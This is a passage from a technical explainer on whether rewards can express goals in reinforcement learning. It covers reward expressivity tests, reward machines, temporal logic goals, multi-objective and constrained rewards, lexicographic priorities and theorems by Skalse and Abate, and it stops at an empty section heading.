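Rewards cannot represent the goal in the other counterexample for a different reason. Suppose the robot's route never passes a certain level crossing, but the owner accepts only a policy that would stop there. An otherwise identical policy that would drive straight over the crossing produces exactly the same deliveries, so the two policies have the same return whatever the rewards are.

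Bowling and colleagues call this the "steady state" type of counterexample and the two-route example the "entailment" type. Because they derive preferences between policies from preferences over histories, two policies that produce the same histories with the same probabilities must rank equally, and the owner's demand about the crossing violates this requirement. One could object that it's reasonable to care what a robot would do in an emergency that never happens. But a reward for stopping at the crossing ranks the two policies correctly if the owner thinks there is even a one in a thousand chance of the robot reaching it, so the example only works for someone who cares about behaviour in circumstances that she is certain will never arise.

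The two-route example instead violates the temporal indifference axiom, as does wanting coffee only after cake. The owner prefers the tunnel for the afternoon after a morning on the bridge, but prefers the bridge after a morning in the tunnel. Bowling and colleagues describe only one of the two mornings, but the contradiction is clearest with both. Someone who just likes afternoon tunnel trips would also prefer the tunnel after the bridge.

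### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice can find out whether her task is expressible without trying reward functions one by one. The return of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes a given action in a given state. Once she has calculated the weights, the requirement that one policy beat another by at least ε is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. She can then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find rewards within fixed bounds that make ε as large as possible. A suitable reward function exists only if the largest possible ε is positive, in which case the rewards she has found are one.

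In the two-route example, the inequalities include V₁₂ ≥ V₁₁ + ε and V₂₁ ≥ V₂₂ + ε. Adding them gives V₁₂ + V₂₁ ≥ V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε. Since V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, ε cannot be positive.

For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare each one with the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time, and this process has to pass through one of these neighbours. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only 8 neighbours.

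The test runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. But a complete ordering has to list every policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the running time for orderings does too. The polynomial bound also depends on allowing any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem for orderings is NP-hard if rewards must be 0 or 1, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. In their proof, a reward of 0 stands for false and a reward of 1 for true. Requiring a gamble among three states to be worth more than nothing then means "at least one of these three is true", and enough of these requirements together form a logic problem that is already known to be hard.

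Alice might also want one reward function for several environments. She can pool the inequalities from all of them, but the pooled problem may have no solution even if each environment has one. Abel and colleagues give an example with two rooms and two buttons. In the first environment, the left button keeps the agent where it is and the right button moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The task is to press left in room A and right in room B. An agent that does this ends up staying in room A in the first environment and in room B in the second, so no reward for being in a room works for both. Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards for actions can fail in similar ways, but in this example a reward of 1 for each correct press would work in both environments.

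To see how often tasks are inexpressible, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings and ran the test on every set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The expressible fraction fell as the sets got larger, and most strikingly as the policies in a set became less alike. It was clearly higher for the loose version than for the strict one.

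Similarity matters in the strict version because, when every policy visits every state, two policies that differ in more than one state can't be the only optimal ones. Mixing their actions produces other policies that are also optimal. With four states and three actions, 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs differ in a single state. The experiments show that inexpressible tasks are not rare among arbitrary sets of policies, but they don't show how common they are among tasks people want done. Someone who accepts two policies usually has a reason that applies to both, and that reason may be easy to express as a reward.

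In another experiment, the agent had to cross a small grid containing a goal and a fire, with a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each move. Alice accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Abel and colleagues used the linear program to design a reward and compared it with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward, it ended slightly short of matching an acceptable policy perfectly, because that reward makes less cautious policies optimal. The designed reward had a large advantage, since Alice had to know the acceptable policies before she could construct it.

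### One remembered bit

Abel, Dabney and colleagues point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that when a task fails the test, the state may be missing something the task depends on. In the two-route example, the missing information is which route the robot took that morning. Adding this bit splits "afternoon" into "afternoon after the bridge" and "afternoon after the tunnel". The reward can then be 1 for an afternoon trip by the other route and 0 for everything else, which is Markov in the three new states.

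| Morning and afternoon | Return if the bridge pays 1 and the tunnel 0 | Return if switching routes in the afternoon pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Bridge, tunnel | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Tunnel, bridge | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Tunnel, tunnel | 0 | 0 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the other two in the middle column, but not in the last column, because there the reward for the afternoon depends on the morning. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple procedure for constructing states that, according to Bowling and colleagues, resolves this counterexample. For the task of moving in one direction on a grid, the state only has to include the first direction. Some attitudes to risk can be handled in the same way, by including the rewards received so far. Adding history to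 the state doesn't help with the level crossing, because no history contains a visit to it.

Both the robot and the owner need the extra bit, as with the record of scraped cars. Without it, a robot that varies its morning route cannot tell which afternoon route will be rewarded.

### Reward machines

The two-route example is small enough that the missing bit can be worked out by hand. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated this in their 1996 paper *Rewarding Behaviors*, which attaches rewards to formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The agent receives a formula's reward in any state where the formula is true. The formulas refer only to the past, so a reward never depends on events that haven't happened yet. The paper's algorithm works out what information to add to the state.

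A more recent approach is to write the memory directly as a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. A "labelling function" detects when the agent reaches the coffee, reaches the office or steps on a decoration. The reward machine responds to each event as follows.

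| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches the office | No coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |

Suppose the agent goes to the office first. The machine stays in "no coffee" and gives no reward. The agent then walks to the coffee, which moves the machine to "has coffee", also without reward. When the agent returns to the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the task ends. The agent may have entered the office by the same move both times, but the reward was 0 the first time and 1 the second. The reward is therefore Markov in the agent's location and the machine state together, but not in the location alone. Any standard learning algorithm can treat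 each pair of location and machine state as a single state, and every policy has the same expected return as before.

There are more combined states to learn about, but an agent that knows the machine can learn about several of them from each move. It can calculate what the reward and the next machine state would have been from every other machine state. When the agent visits the office without coffee, it also learns how to get there once it has coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this addition still converges to an optimal policy.

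They also tried training a separate skill for each stage. This is often faster, but it can end in a worse policy because the best way to complete one stage can depend on the stages after it. For example, the skill for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee, even if coffee further away would make the whole trip shorter.

### Counting, noise and raw observations

A machine with one state can produce any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can also distinguish between histories, but only by patterns that a finite automaton can recognise. These patterns, called regular languages, include sequences, loops and alternatives.

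A finite-state machine cannot count without an upper limit. Suppose the owner rewards the robot at the end of the day only if it has delivered exactly as many parcels as it collected. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10, so a machine with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of collections. From then on, it treats the two cases identically, although they require different numbers of deliveries. A larger machine can handle more parcels, but every finite machine has a limit.

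*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this limit by using a language whose rules can store values. One rule requires an agent to come back south exactly as far as it went north, however far that was. The resulting machine can have infinitely many states. An earlier system based on the same language hid the machine's state from the agent, so the same action in the same place could earn different rewards for no reason the agent could see. Donnelly and colleagues let the agent see the machine's state, and their agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

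Ordinary reward machines also output exact numbers, which is a problem when an agent has to infer the machine from noisy rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an agent has to collect equipment, find gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices fluctuate. If the agent already knows the machine, the noise does little harm, because only the average reward for each transition affects which policy is optimal, and Q-learning converges with noisy rewards anyway. But an agent that has to infer the machine may find that none fits the rewards it receives, or it may add more and more states to explain random variation in prices.

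Corazza and colleagues, who published a shorter version of this work in 2022, therefore let each transition have a probability distribution over rewards. Their method treats an observed reward as consistent with a transition if it is close enough to that transition's average. The noise must have a known bound and be small enough not to hide the difference between two averages. For example, the method could not reliably distinguish a reward drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.2 from one drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Noise limits what an agent can learn about a machine, but it doesn't make any more goals impossible to express with rewards.

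The labelling function is a more practical obstacle, because someone has to write one for each environment and make sure it detects every event a task might need. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces it with formulas about the raw observations, which determine when the machine changes state. A formula might check, for example, whether the agent's coordinates fall within a certain range. The paper's main example rewards an agent for visiting two offices in order and then returning to its starting point, and it works with continuous positions as well as on a grid. The algorithms performed as well as existing reward machine methods.

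Krug and Neider allow these formulas to refer only to the current observation. An earlier proposal by Zhou and Li let both the formulas and the rewards depend on the entire history. Krug and Neider object that this makes the machine unnecessary in theory, because a suitable reward function could do everything by itself. The same objection applies to putting the whole history into the state. A reward machine is informative because it specifies how little of the past the reward depends on.

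### Goals that are never finished

Temporal logic can also describe endless behaviour. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for "always" and "eventually", which together can express the goal that a robot keep returning to its charger forever. *Rewarding Behaviors* avoided goals of this kind by using formulas about the past. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the LTL objective as the expected truth value of a formula, which is the probability that the agent's endless history satisfies it.

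A reward machine can run forever, but each reward it gives can depend only on what has happened so far, and no finite number of visits to the charger shows that the visits will continue. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) concludes that reward machines are less expressive than LTL because they cannot specify properties of infinite sequences.

The obvious reward for the charger goal is 1 per visit. With γ = 0.9, a robot that charges at each of the first ten steps and never again has a return of about 6.5. A robot that charges at the first step and then at every tenth step forever has a return of only about 1.5, even though only the second robot satisfies the goal. Without discounting, the second robot has the higher total from step 101 onwards. But a robot that charges every fifth step then ranks above one that charges every tenth, although both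 satisfy the goal equally. Charging at every step is the best policy under the undiscounted reward, and it satisfies the goal, but the reward doesn't represent the goal in the full sense.

### The price of memory

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so Abel and colleagues doubted that an agent could realistically learn from rewards that depend on the history in arbitrary ways. This is one reason they concentrated on Markov rewards.

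The memory doesn't need to distinguish between all these histories. Two histories can share a memory state if every continuation would earn the same rewards after either one. In the two-route example, all histories that end with the same morning route can share a state, so one bit is enough however long the robot has been working.

Other goals allow much less grouping. An agent that must collect coffee and mail in either order and bring both to the office needs four machine states: neither, coffee only, mail only and both. With ten items to collect in any order, it needs 1,024. On a grid of 165 positions, the size Krug and Neider use, this gives 168,960 combinations of position and machine state. If the agent must collect the items in a fixed order, it only has to remember how many it has, so eleven machine states are enough.

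Memory with no fixed limit can be easy or hard to describe. The owner who compares collections with deliveries needs to track only the difference between them, although that number can grow without bound. Rewarding the robot for each address it visits for the first time requires a list of every address visited so far. With 30 addresses, there are already more than a billion possible lists, and if the city never stops growing, no fixed amount of memory is enough. The designer knows what these lists must contain, but may not know what the memory must contain when it belongs to another agent.

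## Can one number stand for several goods?

Memory lets a reward depend on the past, but the reward at each step is still a single number. Suppose the delivery robot now takes supplies to a remote clinic. Its owner cares about the food and medicine it brings, its battery, and the safety of people on the road. To combine these into one reward, she has to decide how much of one good makes up for a shortage of another.

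In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different attitudes to time and risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective.

The best argument for using a single number is that it makes an agent's abilities work together. Researchers on the board game Go used to study openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had great trouble combining the results. The program AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and developed all these abilities already integrated. Silver and colleagues also argue that a general method for maximising reward will cover the special cases, whereas methods designed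 for one special case seldom generalise.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that methods for vectors are the more general ones, because a scalar is just a vector with one component. Their most practical argument is that people change their minds. A robot that has learned about food and medicine separately can switch to a new trade-off almost immediately, while one that has learned only from a combined total has no basis for doing so. Separate numbers also let the robot explain which good it sacrificed for which, and call in a human when it meets an unfamiliar trade-off, such as one caused by a parrot flying loose in an automated factory.

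Vamplew and colleagues also object on grounds of safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

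These are good reasons to keep separate counts, but they don't prove that one number can't express the final trade-off. An agent with a vector reward still needs a rule for choosing between vectors, and that rule may work by giving each vector a single score. AlphaZero is equally weak evidence that one number is enough, because winning a game is a single good. The "reward is enough" thesis requires only that some rewards produce intelligence, so it could be true even if many goals couldn't be expressed as rewards.

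Sutton has also taken a stronger position. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, he responded to a 2015 talk on the subject by saying "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". McGill University lecture slides titled *Reward is Enough*, like the 2021 paper, contain a more cautious slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough", which leaves open whether every goal is a reward.

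### Where fixed weights fail

Suppose the robot can carry 10 kg of food, 10 kg of medicine, or only 4 kg of each because a mixed load needs a heavy divider. The clinic's patients need both, so the owner judges a delivery by the smaller of the two amounts.

| Load | Food | Medicine | Value with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Value with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
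| Medicine only | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, the mixed load is always worth 4 and the better of the other two is worth at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot take the mixed load. Vamplew and colleagues say such options lie in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

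But a scalar reward can handle this example if the owner sets the reward to the smaller amount, which is 4 for the mixed load and 0 for the others. The example is therefore an argument against adding up the goods with fixed weights, not against using one number.

Adding rewards over several trips also fails if each trip's reward is the smaller of the amounts of food and medicine delivered. Bringing 10 kg of food today and 10 kg of medicine tomorrow is better for the clinic than bringing two mixed loads with 4 kg of each, but the first plan gets a total reward of 0 and the second gets 8. The owner can fix this by including the clinic's stocks in the state and rewarding any increase in the smaller stock. The first plan then gets 0 for the first trip and 10 for the second.

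The mixed load is also worse if the owner cares only about averages. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between food and medicine delivers an average of 5 kg of each, compared with 4 kg of each in the mixed load, but on any one day the clinic gets only food or only medicine. Concave regions therefore matter when each outcome has to be balanced, or when the robot isn't allowed to randomise.

### Constraints on averages

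A goal about averages can be even harder to express with a single reward. In a constrained MDP, the agent has several reward functions and maximises the expected return from one while keeping the expected return from each of the others above a threshold. Szepesvári (2020) asks in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* whether such problems reduce to ordinary MDPs.

His simplest example has one state and two actions. In the robot's case, the actions are taking the main road and taking a quiet road, which uses 1 more unit of battery. The owner has promised residents of the main road that the robot will take the quiet road at least half the time on average. The policy that keeps this promise using the least battery takes the quiet road with probability ½.

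To turn this into a single reward, the owner could add a bonus of λ for each trip on the quiet road. If the robot takes that road with probability x, its expected reward, relative to the main road, is (λ − 1)x. The robot should therefore never take the quiet road if λ is below 1 and always take it if λ is above 1. If λ is 1, every policy has an expected relative reward of 0. The right policy is then optimal, but so is never taking the quiet road, which breaks the promise. This follows from the earlier result that an MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

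Szepesvári compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. A player has a reason to stay balanced only because the opponent could adapt. The bonus must be able to adapt too, so he raises it while the robot falls short of the promise and lowers it while the robot does more than it promised. In his simulation, the policy settled at ½, slowly and with oscillations, when the bonus adjusted much faster than the policy. When he reversed the speeds, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes.

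The learner in this method can receive one number at every step. But no fixed reward function produces those numbers, because the bonus depends on how well the policy has been meeting the requirement.

The impossibility result also assumes that the MDP keeps the same states and actions. If the state records which road the robot took last, a Markov reward can make the robot alternate between the two roads. If γ = 0.9 and the robot starts with the quiet road, that road gets 5.26 of the total discounted weight of 10, so the robot keeps its promise at slightly more than the minimum cost.

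Deterministic policies like this have practical advantages, since customers may not accept that a dice roll decided how a company treated them, but they can be much harder to find. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy, while deciding whether any deterministic policy without memory meets the constraints is NP-hard. Szepesvári proves this with a traveller who earns 1 on each departure from home. With four towns, including home, and γ = ½, repeatedly touring all four gives a total discounted reward of 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …, or 16/15. Two constraints can require exactly that total, so deciding whether such a policy can meet them means deciding whether such a tour exists, which is known to be NP-hard.

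### How a constraint breaks independence and continuity

Bowling and colleagues use another small example to find out which axioms constrained goals violate. An agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time, and the four possible histories have these totals:

| History | Main reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected constrained reward at or above 0. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A averages 0.5 on the main reward and 0 on the constrained one, so it meets the constraint. B scores 1 on the main reward but −1 on the constrained one, which violates the constraint, so A is better.

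Now suppose a coin toss replaces either option with RR on heads. A's averages become 0.25 and 0.5, and B's become 0.5 and 0. Both options now meet the constraint, and B has the higher main reward, so B is better. Independence rules out this reversal, because the added chance of RR is the same in both cases.

Before the toss, the agent plans to take B on tails. But if the coin lands tails, RR is no longer possible, so B breaks the constraint and the agent prefers A. The goal violates sequential consistency as well as independence, so rejecting independence is not enough to defend it.

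Continuity fails because the constraint has a sharp edge. Let D be an even chance of LR or RR, which averages 0 on both rewards. A is better than D, and D is better than LR, which breaks the constraint. Some mixture of A and LR should therefore be exactly as good as D. But even the smallest chance of LR pulls the constrained average below 0 and makes the mixture worse than D. With no chance of LR, the mixture is just A, which is better than D. (Bowling and colleagues print RR as the worst option and call it infeasible, but its constrained reward is 1. The argument works with LR.)

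In another of Szepesvári's examples, what an agent may do when it starts on the left oddly depends on how often it could have started on the right. On the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. On the right, it has no choice and earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the constrained reward must average at least 0 across starts. An agent that always starts on the left must therefore stay there, but one that starts there only 60% of the time may move in up to two-thirds of those cases.

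This is reasonable for the owner of a large fleet. If she limits the fleet's total noise, quiet trips by some robots allow noisy trips by others. But she can treat the fleet's actual total as part of the outcome and give a low utility to outcomes that exceed the limit. Those preferences can satisfy independence, and a reward can express them if the state records the running total. The axioms are a stronger objection to excusing the noise of a single robot's only trip on the grounds that it might have made a quiet trip instead.

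### Priorities without a price

An owner might also put safety strictly before speed. She compares policies by the chance of injury and considers speed only if those chances are exactly equal. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

No finite penalty makes a robot put avoiding injury ahead of speed in every gamble. If a fast delivery is worth 1 more than a slow one and the penalty for an injury is a million, the robot will accept just under a one-in-a-million added risk of injury to deliver faster. Raising the penalty to a billion makes the acceptable risk a thousand times smaller, but still not zero. This is because the real numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number.

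As Bowling and colleagues recount, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to utilities with several dimensions. The owner's utility would then be a pair of numbers, one for safety and one for speed, and she would compare safety first, with speed only breaking ties. Each number could still be the expected sum of stepwise rewards, so her goal departs from only one of the reward hypothesis's four commitments, the use of a single number.

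Whether a scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering depends on what is being ordered, although Vamplew and colleagues say that none can. Suppose safety takes priority over speed, safety varies continuously, and each level of safety has a fast and a slow option. A utility function would have to leave a gap between the two options' values at every level, and no two gaps could overlap. Each gap would then contain a fraction that no other gap contains. This is impossible because there are more levels of safety than fractions. If there are only countably many histories, as in Bowling and colleagues' setting, a single number can rank the histories lexicographically, but not lotteries over them.

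If the designer knows a finite MDP completely, a large enough penalty per injury can rank all deterministic memoryless policies as the owner does. For example, suppose that any two of these policies either have the same expected number of injuries or differ by at least 1 in 10,000, and that their returns for speed never differ by more than 10. Any penalty above 100,000 per injury is then large enough. It still misranks some randomised policies, because mixing policies can make the difference in expected injuries arbitrarily small. A designer who must state the goal before knowing the environment cannot calculate a penalty that is sure to be large enough.

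Few people would want a strict priority if they saw its consequences. Every trip carries some risk, so a robot that put safety absolutely first would stay at the depot, and speed would almost never matter. "Safety first" usually means a large penalty for injuries or a limit on their probability. A scalar reward can include the penalty, but the limit raises the same problems as other constraints.

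### What vector rewards add

Bowling and colleagues report Miura's 2022 result that multidimensional Markov rewards can express strictly more than scalar ones. Without memory, no scalar Markov reward could express the owner's goal of having the robot use both the bridge and the tunnel every day. Suppose instead that one reward gives 1 for each bridge trip and another gives 1 for each tunnel trip. With γ = 0.9, using each route once a day gives a return of 5.26 on the reward for the route used first and 4.74 on the other, while using the same route twice gives 10 and 0. Only the two policies she wants get at least 4 on both rewards, so that requirement expresses her goal.

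This works only for deterministic policies. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip passes the test because its expected return is 5 on both rewards, even though it uses the same route twice on half of all days. The extra bit of memory described earlier rules this out. Bowling and colleagues also note that the added expressiveness of vector rewards requires violating at least one axiom. In this example, the thresholds are constraints on averages and have all the difficulties of such constraints.

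### Goods that fade at different rates

Weights can also fail when each good has its own discount factor. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis and colleagues with proving in 2022 that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a single scalar objective. Such problems arise naturally when discount factors differ.

Suppose someone can spend each evening watching a film or practising the piano. A film is worth 3, but she cares only about tonight's film, so its discount factor is 0. An evening of practice is worth 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. She judges a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

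| Plan | Films | Practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise every evening | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Film tonight, then practise for ever | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Films for two evenings, then practise for ever | 3 | 16.2 | 19.2 |
| Film every evening | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The best plan is to watch a film tonight and start practising tomorrow. But if she judges her plans the same way tomorrow, the best plan will again be to watch a film and start the next day. She ends up watching a film every evening, which is the worst plan in the table.

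Each objective is an ordinary discounted sum, but their total violates temporal indifference. That axiom requires a one-step delay to shrink all differences in value between later options by the same factor. Here, a delay of one evening multiplies the value of a film by 0 and the value of practice by 0.9, so the film is worth more than practice tonight (3 versus 2) but less tomorrow (0 versus 1.8).

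She can stick to the original plan if the reward depends on the date, so that a film gives a reward of 3 on the first evening and nothing afterwards. If the film's discount factor were 0.5, its weight relative to practice would be multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each evening, and the state would have to include that weight. This adds only one number, but two people with identical tastes who began on different days would spend the same evening differently. Anyone who finds that arbitrary has to give both goods the same discount factor or accept that plans will change.

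### Values that cannot be compared

Unlike in the cases so far, the owner may have no view about how to trade one good for another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and breakfast, as pairs that may have no common measure. It cites Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps, and the economist Robert Aumann criticised it in 1962 as too demanding of the person who has the preferences. The paper recommends that researchers keep using rewards, but ask what each use rules out and consider other ways of describing goals.

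Slightly improving one of two options can show whether someone is indifferent between them or has no view about which is better. Suppose the owner thinks food deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with medicine getting the rest, and can't narrow it further. She prefers one load to another only if it is worth more at every weight in that range. As the weight on food rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the value of the 10 kg food load rises from 3 to 7 and that of the 10 kg medicine load falls from 7 to 3, so she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra kilogram of food would make her prefer the food. But the 11 kg load is worth between 3.3 and 7.7, which is less than the medicine at some weights and more at others, so she still has no preference.

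Her goal therefore corresponds to a set of scalar rewards, one for each weight, with the rule that one load ranks above another only if all the rewards agree. No single reward in the set represents her goal, because each one ranks pairs of loads that she leaves unranked.

A single choice of what to load shows very little about whether the robot has an exchange rate between food and medicine, since some reward makes almost any choice optimal. A common reply is that the robot must have had a rate all along, because it has to load something and whatever it takes in effect trades one good against the other. Supporting that reply would require a pattern of choices that only one ranking could explain.

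Suppose the robot keeps whatever it is carrying unless every weight favours a swap. It won't swap medicine for 10 kg or 11 kg of food, and it won't swap either food load for medicine. If a single number for each load explained these refusals, medicine would have to be exactly as good as both food loads, which would make them equally good. But the robot does swap 10 kg of food for 11 kg. It always acts, yet no scalar ranking of the loads explains its choices. One could add the current load to the state and reward the robot for keeping it, but that reward would only copy the behaviour, as the imitation reward did.

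The reply works better as a warning. If the robot instead accepts any swap it doesn't consider worse, it may trade 11 kg of food for medicine, then trade the medicine for 10 kg of food, and end up with less food than it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it has already given up, by favouring what it already has, or by settling on one weighting of food against medicine and keeping to it. Only the fixed weighting makes it an agent that maximises a single number.

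Even then, whoever sets the reward has to choose a weight that the owner's preferences don't determine. A robot with a weight of 0.4 on food takes the medicine and one with a weight of 0.6 takes the food, and both respect every preference she has. A scalar reward can thus ensure that the robot never takes a load when she prefers another that is available, but whoever sets it also decides between food and medicine for her.

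## What about goals that are not expected sums?

A robot that settles on one weighting of food against medicine still judges policies by the average of a sum. Its owner may want something else, such as a steady result, even coverage of a district or a good worst case. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) argues that goals like these disprove the hypothesis. The more mildly titled *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) presents the argument as a set of limits on scalar Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank all policies as the goal does, not just to have the same best policy.

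### Three kinds of goal that Markov rewards miss

Skalse and Abate's first theorem is about an agent with several reward functions and a goal that depends only on the expected return from each. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as the goal, then so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards with fixed weights.

The proof uses the same fact as the linear programming test, that every expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two policies have the same expected return on each of the separate rewards, the goal ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns too. The single reward's return therefore cannot change while the other returns stay fixed, and by linear algebra, a weighted sum with this property is a combination of the others. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955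 about combining several people's preferences into a group's.

The theorem excludes strict priorities, thresholds and maximizing the smallest expected return, except in degenerate cases. In one such case, the same reward has the smallest expected return under every policy, so the others never matter.

Suppose a robot delivers food and medicine, and its score is the smaller of the two average amounts. Always bringing 10 kg of food scores 0, and so does always bringing 10 kg of medicine, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 5 because it averages 5 kg of each. This violates independence, so no utility function over histories can reproduce the ranking, however much information the state includes. A scalar reward can, however, score each delivery by the smaller of its two amounts, which is a different goal.

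The second theorem is about risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate asked whether a second Markov reward could do this to the returns from the first. They proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put all conceivable histories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. At those discount factors, then, a second Markov reward cannot make each extra unit of the original return add less than the one before.

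For example, suppose that γ = 0.5 and three kinds of step have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A single 1 followed by endless zeros has a return of 1, and so does an endless run of 0.5s. A second reward function that orders histories in the same way must also give these two histories equal returns, so its middle reward must be halfway between the other two. The same argument determines any other intermediate reward, because patterns of high and low steps can produce every return between the two extremes, just as binary digits can produce every number between 0 and 1.

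Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but it can't simply be dropped. With γ = 0.2, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 order all histories the same way as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. In both cases, the first step at which two histories differ decides their order, because it makes a difference of at least 0.4, while all later steps together, discounted to that step, make a difference of at most 0.25.

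The theorem also covers histories that the environment makes impossible. If the environment is a tree, with only one path to each state, a second reward can be chosen so that its return equals any function of the original return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not carry over to another environment. But including the history in the state turns any environment into a tree, so the exception amounts to state augmentation.

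The theorem also doesn't apply if the discount factor can vary with the step, as it can in the Markov Reward Theorem. Suppose the owner values n deliveries at 1 − ½ⁿ, so that each delivery adds half as much as the one before. This is an example of exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion. Rewards can represent this goal if each delivery has a reward of ½ and a discount factor of ½ on everything after it, while all other steps have a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. Three deliveries then have a return of ½ + ¼ + ⅛, which equals 1 − ½³. This works because past deliveries shrink the value of all later ones by the same factor, so they never change which gamble is better.

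### What the agent could have done

The third theorem is about what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as what happens. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a bridge that is two-way in one town and one-way in another, with no other way back. The robot makes the same moves in both towns, but crossing is acceptable only in the first. In each town, the owner can work out which places allow a return and penalise the robot for entering any others, but no single Markov reward ranks policies correctly in both towns. This is an instance of a general theorem that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but none can express it in every environment unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. Both parts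 of the theorem follow almost immediately from the definitions.

Skalse and Abate think the first half helps little, because the designer would have to list the acceptable states by hand, and reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent pursue a task in unknown surroundings. They also give a practical reason for wanting modal tasks. A robot trained in a simulator that underestimates some danger may be safer if it avoids places where an accident could quickly happen, not just accidents themselves.

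The same history is acceptable in one town and unacceptable in the other, so this goal, unlike the risk example, isn't a preference over histories. Including the missing fact in the observations fixes this. If the robot sees a one-way sign, the two histories differ and a Markov reward can treat them differently. Without a sign, the robot has to learn the fact. Skalse and Abate sketch, but did not implement, an algorithm in which the agent learns, alongside its main task, how well it could return to the start from each state. The agent multiplies its main reward by a number that falls to zero where return is impossible. It would still add up one number per step, but the numbers would change as it learned more about the environment.

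### A penalty for variance

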